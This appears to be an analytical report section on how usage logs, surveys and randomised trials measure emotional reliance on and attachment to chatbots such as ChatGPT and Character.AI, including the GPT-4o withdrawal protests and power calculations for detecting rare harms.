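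The missing apps could still account for a large part of all emotional *messages*. Someone who sends a Character.AI boyfriend 200 messages a week writes as many as forty people who each send ChatGPT five messages about their relationships. Kirk and colleagues note that services offering companions, including Snapchat's My AI, have attracted hundreds of millions of users. They also cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use chatbots for companionship, a group that neither the Claude figures nor the large ChatGPT study includes.

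### Attachment is a harder gap to close

Surveys find much more attachment than OpenAI does, and the difference between counting messages and counting people cannot explain the gap, because both count people. In the American survey, 24% of companion users would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", and 11% would generally rather talk with AI than with friends or family. These groups are about 6.5% and 3% of all adult internet users. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is a twentieth of the second, even though its own example of emotional reliance is someone who prefers talking to AI over talking to real people.

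Some of the gap must arise because people don't always tell a chatbot how they feel about it. A man may prefer ChatGPT to his friends, but OpenAI's classifier can't detect that in a week when he asks only about his garden. OpenAI is also looking for something more serious than a preference. People may choose AI in a survey because it responds patiently or is available at night, and still see their friends as often as before. The 0.15% probably misses many people who feel attached to a chatbot, and the 3% probably includes many who are no worse off for preferring one.

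## What usage logs and trials can each detect

Phang and colleagues compared voice with text twice and got different results. In 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, most affective cues appeared three to ten times as often when people spoke as when they typed. In the four-week trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations had more emotional content. Fang and colleagues counted cues by message and found that people assigned to text shared problems and sought support more often than those assigned to voice. Phang and colleagues counted by conversation and also found the most affective cues from ChatGPT in text, but they found no clear pattern in what users wrote or said.

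Their explanation is that people who want emotional contact choose voice. That choice alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose 20 conversations in 1,000 are emotional, and people use voice for half of those but only a tenth of the other 980. Then 10 of 108 voice conversations are emotional (9.3%), compared with 10 of 892 typed ones (1.1%). The voice conversations are about eight times as likely to be emotional, even though using voice had no effect on anyone's emotions.

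Voice and text users could be the same people. A woman might type questions about spreadsheets at her desk and talk to ChatGPT on the walk home after a bad day. The log comparison was between conversations, so it can't distinguish one person switching between voice and text from a difference between users.

Other factors could explain text's lead in the trial. Fang's team point out that typing is more discreet than talking, so people can confide in ChatGPT on a bus. They also found that the text chatbot disclosed about as much about "itself" as users did about themselves, which may have encouraged them to continue. The text group used ordinary ChatGPT, while both voice versions had added instructions, and the neutral voice was told to be formal.

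Counting by message also makes text seem more emotional than voice, because people who type tend to put several things into one message. Suppose someone describes a bad day in four long typed messages and mentions her feelings in two. If she told the same story aloud, she might take sixteen short turns and mention her feelings in four. The share of emotional messages would be 50% in text and 25% in voice, though both conversations are emotional.

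Even so, the evidence doesn't support the idea that voice itself makes conversations several times as emotional. If it did, some of the increase should have appeared when the researchers assigned people to voice. Speaking may still matter only to people who like speaking to a chatbot, and nearly 70% of the participants had never tried speaking to one. A company looking for its emotional conversations should still use the logs and look in voice, but it should use the trial to predict how adding voice would affect its users.

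### What happens outside the chat

Harm appears in a chat log only if someone mentions it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Five annotators read the conversations and found behaviour related to emotional overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the chatbot, in 63.2% of them and visible harm in 10.5%, or about twelve. That count would miss a user who had stopped seeing friends but never told the chatbot. Companion-app users who donate their chats are also a poor guide to ChatGPT users.

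The same annotations show how much a classifier can miss by reading messages one at a time. The behaviours they recorded appeared in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages. Asking for reassurance is ordinary but may not be when it happens every night for three months. OpenAI has had this problem in its work on crises. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request can look harmless until it is read beside an earlier conversation, so ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about serious warning signs. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

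Even a complete chat history doesn't show what a person would have done without the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found that volunteers with at least moderate symptoms of depression had 14.2% of their ChatGPT conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. Someone who writes to ChatGPT at 2 a.m. may be doing it instead of waking a partner, because they have nobody to wake, or because they work nights. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was replacing human support or adding to it.

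Some reliance never comes up in conversation. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, loneliness fell slightly, although only 3.2% of the topics in those people's AI conversations had been relationships or personal reflection. If giving up AI caused the drop, most of the effect probably came from no longer having conversations that no affective classifier would flag.

A company's logs also omit use of other products. Two weeks after Zhao's trial ended, the people who had stopped for fourteen days reported spending less time on AI than those who had stopped for one (a gap of 0.43 standard deviations). Yet among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in time spent or messages sent. People may have misjudged their own habits or cut back on services that the ChatGPT records don't cover, and neither source alone is enough to tell which.

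### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

While a chatbot is available, its logs can't show how people would react to losing it. OpenAI saw that reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

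When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said its logs showed that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is a good reason to think most people would not notice the change, but 0.1% could still be a lot of people. If 400 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, for instance, it would be 400,000. The figure also measures use, not attachment. It would include a novelist who liked the model's prose, and leave out someone who had loved GPT-4o but moved to another model after the first removal. OpenAI said that the subscribers who asked for it back wanted time to move creative work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth".

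The protests give a rough idea of how many users relied on the model emotionally and how many relied on it practically. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it, for example in a creative business. About 6% did both. Dai and colleagues found emotional use in 30% of the complaints on a different site.

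These are shares of posts by people upset enough to write in public. The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each. In both that sample and the 61,846 posts that Wu collected up to March 2026, many users objected to how OpenAI had made the decision as well as to the loss.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the distress. It compiles 30 cases since 2023 in which a company altered or shut down an AI that people used for companionship. For each case with suitable Reddit data, the researchers used earlier posts and unrelated forums to estimate what people would have written without the change, then compared this with what they did write. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the change. Several rose more when the company had removed the features that sustained the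 relationship.

The method accounts for existing trends, but the rise may overstate the effect of an ordinary update. The team included a change only if it cut off access completely or drew a documented negative reaction. Upset people may also have come to the forums to post while contented ones stayed away, which would raise average distress even if no individual felt worse.

The reaction to GPT-4o's successor also seems to have been milder than the reaction to Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a comparison in which both changes angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion entirely.

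So some people were attached to GPT-4o in a way that a count of its daily users could not reveal. The protests don't show how many there were, or whether the attachment left them worse off. A systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, cautions that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Because OpenAI chose the date of the final withdrawal, it could have learned more by surveying consenting GPT-4o users, and similar people who used other models, before and after that date.

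### Harm that an average conceals

A trial can measure loneliness directly, but it usually compares averages, and a harm that affects few people barely changes the average. If a chatbot makes 1% of participants lonelier by one standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, average loneliness rises by 0.01 standard deviations. With about 327 people in each group, as in the ChatGPT trial, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, about twenty times as large.

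Adjusting for starting levels lets a trial detect smaller differences because it removes variation between people that existed before the trial. If first and last scores correlate at 0.8, the smallest detectable difference falls by 40%, to about 0.13. The table shows how many people each group would need for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change in the average.

| Share who worsen by one standard deviation | Change in the average | People per group, no adjustment | People per group, with adjustment |
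|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 157,000 | 56,000 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1,600 | 560 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 390 | 140 |

Counting the people who became much lonelier, instead of taking an average, doesn't help much. If chatbot use made 1% of a group of 327 much lonelier, that would add about three cases. If another 5% would have become that much lonelier anyway, researchers would have to distinguish 19 cases from 16, and chance alone often changes such a count by four. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show heightened attachment. At that rate, only one or two of the trial's 981 participants would have had it. Usage logs cover enough people to include thousands of such cases, though false alarms make the cases hard to count.

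Fang and colleagues also watched for extreme use in the ChatGPT trial and saw none. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Within this range, the average link between time and dependence was small, with a coefficient of 0.10. The methods section of the paper's first version gives daily time in standard deviations, so this is the difference in dependence for each standard deviation of daily time, not for each extra minute.

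### Who takes part, and for how long

Trials can also miss people who become attached only to a chatbot they have chosen and shaped themselves, as the ChatGPT trial's researchers warned. In that trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

Vulnerable people are another gap in the evidence, although researchers did not always exclude them deliberately. Fang's team required only that participants be adults fluent in English. This excluded teenagers but not people with depression, though someone in a crisis might have struggled to keep up with the daily tasks. Phang and colleagues say they did not directly study vulnerable users. Kirk and colleagues studied a general population, and cite reports of mental health crises as a sign that some people can suffer explicit harm. Zhao's trial admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which could have excluded those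 who depend on it most.

None of these trials can detect effects that take longer than a month to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. At the second survey, the more engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

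This is what one would expect if chatbots slowly displaced company, but the study can't confirm it. The team measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so low well-being could just as well have come first and led people to withdraw. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return. The estimated drop in well-being from chatbot use displacing company was also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. If that figure is right, a trial would need tens of thousands of people to detect the effect.

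The questionnaires may miss some dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who called themselves dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the statements researchers use to measure dependence. For "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", their median answer was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 among people who did not consider themselves dependent. The statement separates the two groups, but a low average score, like the 1.45 in the ChatGPT trial, could include people who would say they were dependent if asked directly. Those people might also mean something milder by "dependent" than the researchers do.

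### Results from models that have changed

Phang's and Fang's teams studied people using GPT-4o, Kirk's team modified Llama-3.1-70B, and Anthropic's 2.9% figure is for Claude in April 2025. Their results could therefore differ because of the models as well as because some used logs and others used trials. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's default model by May 2026 was GPT-5.5 Instant.

Researchers can't repeat the ChatGPT trial exactly. GPT-4o stayed available to software developers after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but Wu notes that the most recent fixed version dates from November 2024. Researchers therefore can't test the later version that people were using when they protested in August 2025.

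Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user picked. Someone who chose GPT-4o for its warmth could have received some of the most personal replies from a different model. If a study of these newer logs compared users by the model they had selected, it would attribute those replies to the wrong model.

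Later changes could have made attachment more or less likely. OpenAI has trained its models to discourage exclusive attachment, but it has also responded to the GPT-4o protests by giving later models more personality and letting users adjust their warmth. The percentages and effect sizes are the findings most likely to be out of date. People's tendency to use voice for emotional conversations should last longer, because it depends more on what they want from a chatbot than on how one model behaves.

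### Following people and changing how much they use

The obvious remedy is to ask people for both their conversations and their answers to questionnaires. Phang's team, Sehgal's team and the ChatGPT trial all collected both, but many people refuse to share their conversations. In an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), only 237 also shared their chat histories, despite a $20 bonus. People with the most private conversations may well be the least willing.

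Guingrich and Graziano asked for chat logs only at the end of their trial, because people who know a researcher will read their messages may write differently. But participants can refuse to share the logs after the researchers have paid for three weeks of their time.

Usage logs linked to questionnaires become more useful when researchers follow the same people for months. Monthly questionnaires matched to dated conversations could show whether heavier chatbot use or the loss of companionship came first, which questionnaires a year apart can't.

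Order still doesn't rule out a third cause, such as an illness that affects both. For that, researchers need to change how much people use a chatbot, and they can do so without forcing anyone. Suppose OpenAI showed a reminder to take a break to a random half of a group of consenting heavy users. The effect of time would then be:

effect per minute = difference in average loneliness ÷ difference in average daily minutes

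If the reminded half used ChatGPT for 54 minutes a day and the others for 60, and the reminded half ended up 0.03 points less lonely, each extra daily minute would account for 0.005 points of loneliness. Everyone is counted in the half they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored every reminder, so break-ups and illnesses should be about equally common in both. The calculation fails if the reminder affects loneliness other than by reducing ChatGPT use, as one that read "Why not ring a friend?" probably would.

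The ChatGPT trial contains a weak version of this experiment. People assigned to text used ChatGPT for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one. The extra time made no detectable difference to loneliness or dependence. But the largest difference in use was only 1.8 minutes a day, voice differs from text in ways other than time spent, and the trial probably undercounted typing time.

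Zhao's 2026 trial comes closest to joining the methods, because it used a randomly assigned ban alongside account records, conversations and almost daily questions. Among people in the fourteen-day group who finished the trial, 81% kept fully to the ban. The daily answers showed that the gap in social contact between the groups widened over the two weeks, which a single questionnaire at the end would have missed. An exploratory analysis suggested that socialising more after the first week partly explained why some people were less lonely at the end.

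The trial was too short and too small to reveal slow or rare harms. The researchers could also compare people who often confided in ChatGPT with people who never did, but the comparison would be rough because so few conversations were emotional.

Researchers could better study rare attachment by using the logs to decide whom to invite to a trial. Suppose a classifier flags people who seem heavily attached, and a third of them are. If limiting chatbot use made the attached people less lonely by one standard deviation and did nothing for the others, average loneliness would fall by 0.33 standard deviations, which a trial could detect with about 140 people in each group. A company would need consent both to contact people about such a study and to analyse their conversations, and those who agreed might be less attached than those who did not. It should also introduce any limit gradually and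 let participants lift it, because the reaction to losing GPT-4o suggests that a sudden cut-off could distress attached participants.
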